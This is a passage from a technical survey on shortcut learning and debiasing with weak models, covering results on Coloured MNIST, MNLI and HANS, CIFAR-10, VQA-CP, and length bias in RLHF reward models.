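These results help explain why the main model needs debiasing, since more training will not remove its shortcut. They give weaker support for using a weak model's mistakes to debias it. In the stacked images the digit always matches the label, so there are no bias-conflicting examples, and a weak model that relies on the digit makes no mistakes that could direct the main model to the vehicle. MNLI and Waterbirds do contain bias-conflicting examples, which keep a large gradient as long as the network relies on the shortcut, so the network has to fit them some other way.

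It is also unclear how far the extreme version applies to natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence for it comes from partly synthetic datasets, because "feature" has no general and rigorous definition. They supply a definition and a proof for networks with one hidden layer. Pre-training is a further complication, because Arpit et al. and Nakkiran et al. started from random weights, whereas BERT has already learned a great deal about language before its first NLI example. It might therefore quickly learn a feature that would be slow to learn from scratch.

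### The too-good-to-be-true prior

The argument from capacity, made in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev et al., 2021), depends less on the details of training. Brains use billions of neurons, shaped by millions of years of evolution, to recognise objects, and engineers have worked on the problem for decades, so a trivial rule is unlikely to solve it everywhere. If a trivial rule does well on a dataset, it probably exploits something peculiar to that dataset. For example, a horse detector may rely on green grass and then fail in snow. A network with very little capacity can find only trivial rules, so whatever it learns to do well is suspect. The paper presents this as a limit on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data.

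Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) similarly argue in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* that a good model for answering questions about images must at least consider the question, the image and how the two might correspond, and that a model too shallow to do this is likely to be modelling dataset bias.

The capacity argument is appealing because a small network stays limited however long it trains, whereas an undertrained one has to be stopped at the right moment. But the argument only makes it improbable that a trivial rule solves the whole task. Such a rule could still be right for good reasons on some of the examples. The argument also depends on the task being difficult, and gives little reason to distrust a trivial rule when the task is easy.

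### Swapping the task and the bias

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested the premise that the bias has to be the easier feature to learn. Their datasets each had two attributes that almost always occur together, which were digit and colour in Coloured MNIST, and object and type of image corruption in Corrupted CIFAR-10. They trained a separate network to predict each attribute, so that the task in one run was the bias in the other, and tested both on data where the attributes were uncorrelated. In the training data for the results below, 99% of the examples were bias-aligned.

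| Dataset | Task | Bias | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Coloured MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The correlation is equally strong in both directions, so its strength cannot explain the difference. Nam et al. call a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on unbiased data and benign if it doesn't. They conclude that a bias is malignant only when it is easier to learn than the task.

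The training curves fit this account. With a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose before it began to fall. With a benign bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. So when a bias is malignant, a network's errors identify the bias-conflicting examples for a period early in training, and the training of an undertrained weak model has to stop during that period.

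When a bias is benign, an ordinary model needs no debiasing. The weak model's failure to detect the bias still matters, because the people applying the method don't know whether the bias is benign. If the task is to name the colour, the weak model learns colour, and product-of-experts training then makes the main model unlearn the task.

Nam and colleagues infer which attribute is easier to learn from the results of training, so the premise is hard to check beforehand. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) rely on the same premise for their method in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, but say that the field still lacks a theoretical definition of "ease of learning".

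### How strong and how common the bias must be

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) expresses "easier" as an inequality, though only for a simplified network. The task has two labels, *y* = +1 or −1, and a biased attribute *a* that equals the label in a fraction *α* of the training examples. The network is linearised, and its logit is the sum of two parts with separate parameters, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature. Each feature has a strength, *β_c* or *β_s*, which determines how much a training step on one example changes the logits of the others.

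At the start of training the average logit is zero, so every example contributes a gradient of size 1/2 towards its own label. All the examples agree about the core feature, and the core part of the network moves towards the right label at a rate of *β_c*/2. They disagree about the spurious feature. A share *α* of them push the spurious part one way and a share 1 − *α* push it the other way, which leaves 2*α* − 1, and a rate of *β_s*(2*α* − 1)/2. On a bias-aligned example the two parts add up, and on a bias-conflicting example they oppose each other. The logit of the right label therefore changes at these initial rates:

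bias-aligned: *[β_c + β_s(2α − 1)] / 2*

bias-conflicting: *[β_c − β_s(2α − 1)] / 2*

The rate for bias-conflicting examples is negative exactly when

*β_s(2α − 1) > β_c*

Fazla and Hashemi prove that, under this condition, there is a period at the start of training when the network's average output favours the right label on every bias-aligned example and the wrong label on every bias-conflicting one. A weak model taken from that period would separate the two groups perfectly.

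| *β_s* | *β_c* | *α* | *β_s*(2*α* − 1) | Rate, bias-aligned | Rate, bias-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 1.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.48 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 0.51 |

When the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, the threshold is *α* = 0.75. At 0.90, the network at first gets the bias-conflicting examples wrong. At 0.60, it learns both groups from the start, but it learns the bias-aligned examples more than twice as fast. A weak model's confidence would therefore still differ between the groups even if its errors did not. The bottom two rows, which imitate the experiment by Nam et al., show that swapping the strengths while keeping *α* at 0.99 makes the negative rate positive. If the spurious feature is no stronger than the core feature,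 the condition cannot hold for any *α*.

The inequality also suggests that a bias stops being useful to a weak model once bias-conflicting examples are common enough. Vandenhirtz and colleagues varied the share of these examples in Coloured MNIST. At 0.5%, ordinary training reached 43.7% accuracy on unbiased test data and their debiasing method reached 71.6%. At 20%, ordinary training reached 94.9% and their method only 85.2%. Two earlier debiasing methods also did worse than ordinary training at that share. They conclude that the bias was probably no longer the easier feature. In the two-label formula, the spurious feature would need to be only 1.01 times as strong as the core feature at *α* = 0.995, but 1.67 times as strong at *α* = 0.8. These figures are not exact for Coloured MNIST, which has ten labels. The crossover point also depends on the dataset. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, their method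 was still ahead at 10% and about level with ordinary training at 20%.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same inequality without considering training. In its model of the data, each example has a core coordinate equal to *y* and a spurious coordinate equal to *B* · *a*, where *B* sets the strength of the bias. The condition for the bias to show is *(2α − 1)²B⁴ > 1*, with *α* as before. Taking the square root gives *B²(2α − 1) > 1*, which is Fazla and Hashemi's condition with *β_s = B²* and *β_c* = 1. When it holds, bias-conflicting examples lie closer to the average of the wrong class than to the average of their own class. A very weak classifier that only compares an example with the class averages would therefore get exactly those examples wrong.

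Nobody can yet use the condition to check whether a real dataset is suitable, because Fazla and Hashemi treat the strengths as unknowns and do not measure them. Their theorem also does not specify how long the initial period lasts, and real networks do not process core and spurious features with separate parameters. In their one observation of a real network, they cut Waterbirds images by hand into bird and background and recorded the outputs of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, for each part during training. For landbirds on land, the logits for the background settled much earlier than those for the bird.

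They also analyse a version in which feature strengths vary between examples, which makes the separation imperfect. The prediction for a bias-conflicting example can move towards the right label from the first step if its core feature is unusually clear or its spurious feature unusually faint. A weak model would get that example right, so the main model's training would give it little weight.

### Objections

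Some biases may be complex, and a weak model would miss them. Clark and colleagues concede in their paper on mixed capacity ensembles that nothing guarantees that a bias is simple, but they argue that simple biases are common in the published research and that complex ones should do less harm because models are less prone to fit them. The first argument is not very strong, because people tend to find biases with simple tools, such as hypothesis-only classifiers and counts of shared words, which would not reveal a complex bias. The second is better, since whatever makes a complex feature hard for a weak model also makes it harder for the main model. But the main model has more capacity and more training, so a bias could be too complex for the weak model and still be easier for the main model than the task. The third shortcut in HANS might be an example, because using it requires a model to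 recognise complete clauses and phrases, which is harder than matching words.

The opposite objection is that simple features may be core features. Li and colleagues note that whether a simple feature is spurious depends on the task, since colour becomes the core feature in Coloured MNIST if the task is to identify the colour. They prefer the term "strong features" for those a network learns whether they are core or spurious. A simple cue can be legitimate even in a hard task. Clark and colleagues give the example of a question that begins "How many", from which a model can infer that the answer is a number without using the image. To retain such knowledge, they suggest using the low-capacity model at test time to rule out answers to which it gives almost no probability, and letting the main model choose among the rest. This helps exclude wrong answers, but doesn't preserve a simple cue that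 identifies the right one. Dagaev and colleagues accept that no one can know in advance whether a shortcut will help or mislead. They adopt the prior that simple solutions to hard problems usually mislead. How often this is wrong is an empirical question about what weak models learn besides the bias.

Larger models can be more biased than smaller ones, which also challenges the idea that weak models are biased because they are weak. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used simulations and two image datasets to test models well beyond the size needed to fit every training example. As model size increased, average test error fell, but error on minority groups could rise, depending on how far the majority outnumbered the minority and how noisy the spurious feature was. In a linear setting, they traced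 the effect to a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible.

Suppose a shortcut fits 950 of 1,000 training examples, and the core feature is noisy and fits 900. A model large enough to memorise the exceptions has to memorise 50 examples if it relies on the shortcut and 100 if it relies on the core feature, so the shortcut requires less memorisation. If we then remove bias-aligned examples at random until 50 of each kind remain, the model still has to memorise 50 examples if it relies on the shortcut, but only about 10 if it relies on the core feature. Sagawa et al. found that discarding majority examples in this way gave low error on the minority even in very large models, whereas giving the minority more weight did not.

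*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) stresses that the result concerns models trained with extra weight on minority groups, so it does not establish that size increases reliance on shortcuts in ordinary training. Extra weight is the relevant case for weak-model debiasing, though, and reweighting loses its effect once the main model fits every example. The 2025 paper also proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its in-distribution test loss, so a model of any size can gain in-distribution accuracy by using the shortcut.

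Stronger models therefore rely on shortcuts too, but the method only requires the weak model's errors to fall on the bias-conflicting examples. A large, fully trained model makes almost no errors on its training set because it has memorised the exceptions. Limited capacity and short training both prevent this memorisation. Arpit and colleagues found that smaller networks took longer to fit the training set, and that the slowdown was greater when part of the data was noise. For a model that has learned only the shortcut, a bias-conflicting example is much like a mislabelled one. The model can fit the example only by memorising it or by learning something closer to the task, and a sufficiently weak model does neither.

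## Models that are weak because they are small

Sanh and colleagues used only small size to make their model weak. They fine-tuned a two-layer BERT with 4 million parameters on the same examples as the main model, BERT-base. The small model reached 67% accuracy on MNLI's development set, compared with 84% for BERT-base. Whether the method works depends on which examples make up the third that the small model gets wrong.

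### What a two-layer BERT gets wrong

To find out what the weak model had learned, they took 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence and sorted them by hand. It had predicted entailment for 51% of them, contradiction for 46% and neutral for only 3%. In 43% of the examples, it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared at least five words. In one of these, the premise was "Conservatives concede that some safety net may be necessary" and the hypothesis was the same sentence with "Democrats" in place of "Conservatives".

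The two known shortcuts fit 86% of the most confident errors. This is strong evidence that the small model had learned them without guidance. However, Sanh and colleagues give no comparison with the examples it classified correctly, and long sentence pairs often share five words. They were also looking for shortcuts that other researchers had already described. They noticed one more, a tendency to predict contradiction when the hypothesis contained words such as "dull" or "boring", but did not measure it.

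A second experiment used a bias of known strength. They added a prefix to the hypotheses of 20,000 MNLI training examples, "0" for contradiction, "1" for entailment and "2" for neutral. The prefix matched the label with probability *p*, and otherwise indicated one of the two wrong labels at random. They trained both models on these examples and tested them on data with prefixes they describe as random. The weak model's accuracy fell quickly as *p* rose, and reached 0% at *p* = 0.9. A model following random prefixes would still be right a third of the time, so the test prefixes were probably all wrong. From *p* = 0.6 upwards, a main model trained with PoE lost accuracy more slowly than one trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy also dropped as *p* approached 1 and bias-conflicting examples became scarce. There were still 2,000 of them at *p* = 0.9, but there would be only 200 at *p* = 0.99.

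### Results on MNLI and HANS

The main results are averages over six runs. The overall HANS figures are the means of the two halves, which are equal in size.

| Model and loss | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, overall | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% | 77.0% |
| Two-layer BERT, ordinary | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
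| BERT-base, PoE | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% | 76.5% |
| BERT-base, PoE with added cross-entropy | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% | 77.6% |

The small model is close to a pure word-overlap rule on HANS, where it predicts "entailment" almost every time. Training BERT-base against it raised accuracy on the non-entailed half from 26.7% to 56.4%. Accuracy on the entailed half fell by 17 points, so overall HANS accuracy rose by only 6.3 points, and MNLI accuracy fell by 3 points. With cross-entropy added to the loss, BERT-base kept most of the overall HANS gain, and its MNLI accuracy fell by only about one point.

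This is about as good as a bias model built by hand, and nobody had to specify the overlap shortcut for the small model. Under PoE, the handcrafted overlap model from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* gave 64.7% on the entailed half and 71.2% on the non-entailed half, averaging 67.9%, with 83.0% on MNLI. But the improvement with the small model was uneven across the three versions of the shortcut. Where the hypothesis was a contiguous part of the premise, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose only from 10.0% to 35.7%. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 points on the non-entailed half and 8 on the entailed half.

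The evidence for other biases is weaker. On the hard part of MNLI, which tests for cues in the hypothesis, any change from PoE was within the spread between runs, and adding cross-entropy gained less than a point. On FEVER's symmetric test set, PoE raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0%, but in-distribution accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.0%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had reached 66.3% there with their claim-only model, so knowing where the bias was still helped considerably.

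Sanh and colleagues also trained on SNLI and tested on seven other sets. PoE improved accuracy from 69.7% to 74.1% on SciTail, a dataset of science questions, and from 58.3% to 62.8% on a dataset about semantic roles. Accuracy fell from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic set that covers many linguistic phenomena, and from 81.2% to 78.1% on SNLI's hard subset. They selected models on each dataset's own development set, so even the gains were obtained with some knowledge of the target dataset.

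Question answering gave a weaker result. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and the correct answer. The two adversarial columns show versions of Adversarial SQuAD that differ in how the distractor sentence was chosen.

| Model and loss | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 88.7 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| Two-layer BERT, ordinary | 41.1 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
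| BERT-base, PoE | 83.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| BERT-base, PoE with added cross-entropy | 86.5 | 56.8 | 61.0 |

Pure PoE lost more than five points on SQuAD and gained almost nothing on the adversarial questions. Adding cross-entropy raised the gains to two to three points. These figures are reported without a spread. The small model had learned much less of this task than of MNLI, and it did even worse on the adversarial questions than on the ordinary ones, so it was probably relying on shortcuts. But its many errors on ordinary questions cannot all come from distractors, and a main model that learns from those errors learns little about distractors in particular.

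### When the small model grows

Sanh and colleagues then tried larger weak models, from 4.4 million to 41.4 million parameters, and kept BERT-base as the main model. As the weak model grew, the main model's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs increased up to a point, while its accuracy on MNLI fell slightly at first and then steeply. With the largest weak model, the main model correctly classified 97% of the non-entailed pairs, 3% of the entailed pairs and 28% of the MNLI examples.

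They conclude that stronger weak models encourage out-of-distribution generalisation at the expense of in-distribution performance. The 3% contradicts this, because the two halves average 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. This main model has inverted the heuristic, nearly always answering "non-entailment" where an ordinary BERT answers "entailment", and is no better at telling whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

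The MNLI result supports the same conclusion. A 41-million-parameter BERT has learned much of the task, and at the PoE optimum the main model subtracts that part too. The remainder often favours a wrong label, which explains why accuracy falls below chance.

A larger weak model is also right and confident on more of the training set, so fewer examples contribute to the main model's gradients. Those that do are mostly examples where the shortcut fails, and a main model trained on little else learns to do the opposite of the shortcut.

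Accuracy on the non-entailed half alone therefore does not show whether a model is robust or has learned an inverted shortcut. Overall accuracy is a stricter test, and the original pair of models passes it, with 68.8% compared with 62.4%, but part of its gain on non-entailed examples may also come from predicting "non-entailment" more often.

### A one-layer network for images

Dagaev and colleagues tried the approach on images with an even simpler weak model. It was a linear classifier, made of one convolutional layer with four channels and a classification layer, with no non-linearity. The main model was a standard image network, either a ResNet-56 or a VGG-11, and both gave similar results. They trained it with a reweighted loss and divided each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch, which kept the overall size of the training signal the same.

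In the experiments, a separate classifier was trained for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10's ten classes. In both classes of a pair, 30% of the training images contained a shortcut. One kind of shortcut was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The second kind was a faint noise pattern over the whole image, different for each class.

Unlike MNLI, these training sets contain no bias-conflicting examples, so the main model cannot learn from cases where the shortcut fails. The shortcut is always correct when present, and 70% of the images don't have it. The main model benefits if the weak model is confident on the images with the shortcut, which reduces their weight in training, and less confident on the rest.

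They measured this by training a logistic regression to tell marked from unmarked images from their weights alone. With weights from the one-layer network, its accuracy was 91.5% for the coloured lines and 90.4% for the noise patterns. With weights from a full-size network of the same architecture as the main model, its accuracy was 70.0% for both. Always predicting "unmarked" would be just as accurate, since 70% of the images are unmarked, so the full-size network's weights gave no usable information about the shortcut. That network had probably fitted marked and unmarked images alike, which makes all the weights small.

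Each main model was then tested on three sets, in which the shortcuts matched the class as in training, indicated the opposite class, or were absent. After ordinary training, accuracy was very high when the shortcuts matched the class and low when they indicated the opposite one. With the one-layer network's weights, accuracy was similarly high on all three sets. Compared with ordinary training, the full-size network's weights raised accuracy somewhat on opposite shortcuts but lowered it on the other two sets.

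The benefit also varied with the difficulty of the pair, and was lower for pairs that an ordinary network already separated well. Dagaev and colleagues measured the benefit by adding the change in the log-odds of a correct answer on images with opposite shortcuts to the change on images without shortcuts. They suggest that for easy pairs, such as frog and ship, the one-layer network may have learned some of the real difference between the classes, which the main model then could not use. This fits their too-good-to-be-true prior, which applies only to hard problems.

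They also propose using small networks to warn of shortcuts, though the same condition limits this use. If a very simple network does almost as well as a large one, the large one may also be relying on a shortcut. They tested this on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, by giving each class its own artistic texture. On the textured images, the small network, a linear classifier, reached 70.1% accuracy and a ten-layer ResNet reached 88.0%. When trained and tested on the original photographs, they reached 8.5% and 41.4%. It is suspicious for a linear classifier to sort photographs into 200 classes with 70% accuracy, and when the networks trained on textured images were tested on the original photographs, both got less than 1% right.

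The accuracy gap between a small model and a large one is harder to interpret on MNIST. With coloured digits, a linear classifier scored 97.0% and a ResNet-56 scored 99.9%, but the scores were also close with ordinary digits, at 90.8% and 99.6%. A small gap can mean either a shortcut or an easy task. Deciding between them takes some judgement about how hard the task should be, and the comparison doesn't show what the shortcut is.

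### Training a small and a large model together

In all these experiments the weak model is trained alone and then frozen. Clark and colleagues had got poor results from a frozen small model, and instead train the small and large models at the same time, a method they call a mixed capacity ensemble. Since the small model is not frozen, they use an extra loss and a constraint to keep the shortcuts in it.

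Write *W(k)* and *M(k)* for the two models' outputs for label *k*, and *P(k)* for how common the label is in the training data. The ensemble's prediction is

*E(k) = W(k) · M(k) · P(k) / Σⱼ W(j) · M(j) · P(j)*

The label frequencies are a separate factor because both models would otherwise learn them, and the product would count them twice. The small model's own prediction *V(k)* is *W(k) · P(k)*, renormalised, and the loss is

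*−log E(y) − γ · log V(y)*

with *γ* = 0.2 in the main experiments. At test time they normally use only the large model, multiplied by the label frequencies.

The extra term makes the total loss lower when the small model learns whatever it can. Suppose two labels are equally common, and a shortcut justifies a logit of 4 for the right one. If the small model supplies all of it, the ensemble's loss is 0.018 and the extra term adds 0.004. If the large model supplies it and the small one gives both labels equal probability, the ensemble's loss is the same, but the extra term adds 0.139. The large model learns the more complicated patterns because the small one cannot represent them.

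This incentive is weak, though. If each model supplies a logit of 2, the extra term is 0.025, only about 0.02 more than with perfect separation, so the large model could easily keep half of the shortcut. Clark and colleagues therefore add a constraint intended to make the two models' outputs independent given the label.

The constraint relies on the result that justified PoE. If the features that the two models extract from the input are independent given the label, multiplying the predictions made from each set gives the right answer, after a correction for the label frequencies. Otherwise, the product is wrong. Suppose both sets of features contain the same cue, which is right 90% of the time. Each prediction gives odds of 9 to 1, so the product gives 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. The expected cross-entropy is then 0.45, compared with 0.33 for predicting 90%. Training can reduce the loss by removing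 the cue from one of the two models, and the extra term makes the loss lower if the cue is removed from the large one.

This works only if each model predicts the label as well as it can from its own features. Otherwise both could learn to be half as confident, and their product would be correct without any separation between them. Clark and colleagues prevent this by splitting each model into a network that produces the features and a small classifier on top. For every batch, a solver fits each classifier to predict the labels as well as possible from its own model's features alone, and the gradient of the ensemble loss passes through that solution back to the features. This bi-level optimisation (one optimisation inside another) needs batches of at least 256 examples with every class well represented, and a penalty on large weights so that a small change in the features does not change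 the best classifier abruptly. Training took about twice as long for an image network and 1.3 times as long for BERT.

The table gives accuracy on test data built to penalise the bias. The right-hand column gives results for a large model trained against a bias model that Clark and colleagues built for the target bias. For HANS, they instead quote the result of the best ensemble from their earlier paper.

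| Test data | Ordinary training | Mixed capacity | Same, without independence | Hand-built bias model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, coloured background | 67.8% | 81.2% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| Digits, one coloured patch | 58.5% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 73.0% |
| Digits, pairs of coloured stripes | 88.8% | 92.4% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Visual questions (VQA-CP) | 57.7% | 66.1% | 37.3% | 70.3% |
| MNLI hard | 75.6% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 79.8% |
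| HANS | 61.0% | 64.4% | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| Animals on misleading backgrounds | 78.4% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 87.7% |

The method improved on ordinary training in every row and slightly beat the hand-built bias model in two. The largest gain on natural data was on VQA-CP, a dataset whose training and test sets differ in the usual answers to each type of question. For questions beginning "What color is", for example, "white" is the most common answer in training and "black" in the test set. Using the small model to rule out nearly impossible answers raised accuracy further, to 68.4%. In-distribution accuracy fell by one point on MNLI, less than one on the animal photographs, and about three on the visual questions, even with this pruning.

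Removing the independence constraint hurt most on VQA-CP, where accuracy fell far below that of ordinary training. Part of the drop came from a poor choice of *γ*, since lowering it to 0.1 brought the unconstrained version back up to 55.8%. The constraint made less than half a point of difference on the two language tests and was slightly harmful on the animal images. The large network fitted almost every training image in the animal dataset, and Clark and colleagues think this left the inner optimisation without a well-behaved solution. Solving for the classifiers without passing the gradient through the solution did worse than the full method on every dataset where training converged.

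They also ran the method with the same architecture in both roles. The results were consistently poor, often worse than with no debiasing, and the model in the weak role often matched or beat the other on in-distribution data. This makes sense given the extra loss term, which rewards the weak model for every useful pattern it learns, including the task itself. Only limited capacity prevents it from learning them all.

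Even when two networks differ in size, the smaller one may not be the one that learns the bias. In *DeNetDM*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) trained a shallow and a deep network together by adding their features and passing the sum to a shared classifier, with no extra loss on the shallow network. By the end of training, the deep network had learned the bias and the shallow one had learned the core feature, the reverse of what the capacity argument would suggest.

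To explain this, they derive a bound on the probability that a feature of rank *r* is still present at depth *d*, where rank is roughly the number of dimensions needed to represent the feature. The bound is proportional to *r*^(−*d*), so if colour had rank 2 and digit shape rank 3, it would favour colour by a factor of 3.4 at three layers and 7.6 at five. The result assumes that both features predict the label equally well, which is not quite true when some examples conflict with the bias. But it fits what Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues found in fully connected networks with three to five layers on Coloured MNIST. Even before training, the digit was harder to recover from the output of a deeper network, and depth affected the digit more than it affected the colour.

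This is less of a problem for a weak model trained on its own. In the same experiments, both the three-layer and the five-layer network learned colour early in training, so a shallow network does pick up the shortcut. The roles are reversed only when two networks have to divide the information between them. A designer who trains both models at once therefore cannot rely on depth alone to put the bias in the smaller one, and needs something like Clark and colleagues' extra loss to assign the roles.

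### Examples that a shallow model forgets

A small model's mistakes can also be useful without changing the loss. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) train a shallow model for five epochs and record which training examples it gets right after each epoch. They call an example forgettable if the model gets it right and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. They then fine-tune a large model for three epochs on the full dataset, and for three more at a lower learning rate on the forgettable examples alone.

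The shallow models were a bag-of-words classifier with 560,000 parameters and a recurrent network with 2 million. On MNLI, the bag-of-words model had 63,390 forgettable examples out of 392,703. Across all training pairs, 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of the others have a word such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis. Among the forgettable examples, the shares are 9.9% and 11.5%, so the link between these words and contradiction has almost disappeared. Word overlap is normally higher in entailed pairs, but in the forgettable examples it is slightly lower. The bag-of-words model had clearly used both shortcuts, and examples that conflict with them make up a larger share of those it forgot.

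| Examples in the extra fine-tuning stage | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| 63,390 random examples | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Forgotten by BERT itself (17,748) | 83.0% | 68.9% |
| Forgotten by the recurrent network (46,740) | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| Forgotten by the bag-of-words model (63,390) | 83.1% | 70.5% |

The comparison with random examples rules out extra training as the explanation. BERT's own forgettable examples also helped, but less than the small models' did. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues checked whether this was only because BERT forgets fewer examples, and found that a random subset of the bag-of-words model's examples, equal in number to BERT's, was still significantly better. A small model seems to give a cleaner selection, perhaps because it memorises fewer of the exceptions.

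The bag-of-words model's forgettable examples raised accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8% but lowered it on QQP by about two points. On FEVER, they raised accuracy on the symmetric test set from 57.7% to 61.0% and in-distribution accuracy by a point. Larger main models were more robust to begin with but still improved. XLNet-large, a stronger pre-trained model of the time, went from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS.

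The model has to be trained on the full dataset before it is trained on the hard examples. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT only on the 63,390 forgettable examples, it reached 68.2% on MNLI, compared with 79.9% for the same number of random examples. Trained only on its own forgettable examples, BERT reached 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS, the latter well below chance. Hard examples alone do not represent the task, and a model trained only on them can learn the reverse of the shortcuts, much as in the capacity sweep.

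Some of the improvement on HANS may come from a change of threshold. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that an ordinary BERT could already tell HANS's entailed pairs from the others to some degree, but only if the confidence threshold for answering "entailment" was very high. After the extra fine-tuning, the best threshold was the usual 50%. BERT had become less likely to answer "entailment" when the words matched. On the high-overlap pairs in MNLI's development set, its accuracy correspondingly fell from 89.9% to 85.1% for entailed pairs and rose from 85.5% to 86.9% for non-entailed pairs.

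The gains also did not extend to every bias. Fine-tuning on the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples brought no improvement on MNLI's hard subset, a set of stress tests or Adversarial NLI, a dataset that annotators wrote to fool existing models. For the hard subset, the researchers then trained a recurrent network that read only the hypothesis, and fine-tuning on the examples it forgot raised accuracy from 76.5% to 78.0%. They suggest that simple models given the full input mostly learn the most informative shortcuts, such as word overlap, and that weaker shortcuts still require a purpose-built model. Sanh and colleagues' results on the hard subset are consistent with this. Clark and colleagues gained two points there with an unrestricted small model, but a hypothesis-only bias model gained about four.

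### Small experts for reward models

The most direct use of the idea in large language models is in reward models. A reward model scores responses to a prompt, and developers train it on pairs of responses marked with the one people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses. If people prefer the longer response somewhat more often, the reward model can learn to reward length, and the language model then learns to be wordy.

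Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, paired a main reward model of 7 billion parameters with a "bias-only" expert of 560 million. They trained both at once, multiplied their outputs, and discarded the small expert before reinforcement learning. They gave the small expert a higher learning rate because they expected small models with high learning rates to learn coarser information. They recommend three times the main model's rate, but the settings they list make it 1.6 times. They also added random noise to the small expert's word embeddings. The noise obscures what a response means but not how long it is, so the design favours length as a shortcut even though the small expert is never given the length directly.

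Language models trained with the method wrote shorter responses. The Alpaca-based model's responses had an average length of 513 before reinforcement learning, 689 after training with an ordinary reward model and 586 with the debiased one. The other two language models had little excess length to remove (503 against 485 for one and 513 against 507 for the other). Human annotators preferred the debiased Alpaca model's responses to the ordinary one's 57.5% of the time, with ties counting half, and GPT-4 preferred them 59.6% of the time. GPT-4 tends to favour longer responses when judging, so its preference for the shorter ones is more convincing.

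It is less clear that the small expert isolated length. The correlation between score and length fell only from 0.39 to 0.30 for the reward model based on BLOOMZ, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for the one based on Alpaca. Debiasing improved accuracy at predicting human preferences by at most 0.6 points, from 66.9% to 67.5%, and there is no measure of spread to judge this difference by. Shen and colleagues also varied the size of the experts from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. At every size the bias-only expert was less than a point behind the main one, and at the largest size the bias-only expert was right 66.7% of the time.

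The expert's accuracy of 66.7% suggests that it learned more than length, probably including some of what people actually value in a response. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same collection of human preferences and found that the preferred response was the longer one in 58% of the test pairs. A rule that always picks the longer response would therefore be right about 58% of the time. Shen and colleagues claim only to reduce length bias, and note that they tested on two datasets with a limited number of human judgements.

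Zhao and colleagues also use a small second model, whose only input is the length of the response. They first train an ordinary reward model, which acquires the length bias. Then they train the small model to predict the reward model's scores from length, by maximising the correlation between its output and those scores. Finally, they continue training the reward model on human preferences with a penalty on that correlation, switching between training the two models every eight steps. The small model can fit a curve, and the one it learned was steep for short responses and flat for long ones. A fixed deduction per word, the simplest remedy for length bias, would therefore penalise long responses too much.

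As a result, accuracy fell on pairs where people had preferred the longer response and rose on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell slightly, as expected, since people had preferred the longer response in 58% of the test pairs. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with two that assume a linear relation, but not with Shen and colleagues' product of experts. Zhao and colleagues' small model never receives the text, so it cannot learn part of the task by accident. But someone has to know that length is the problem, and weak models were meant to remove that requirement.

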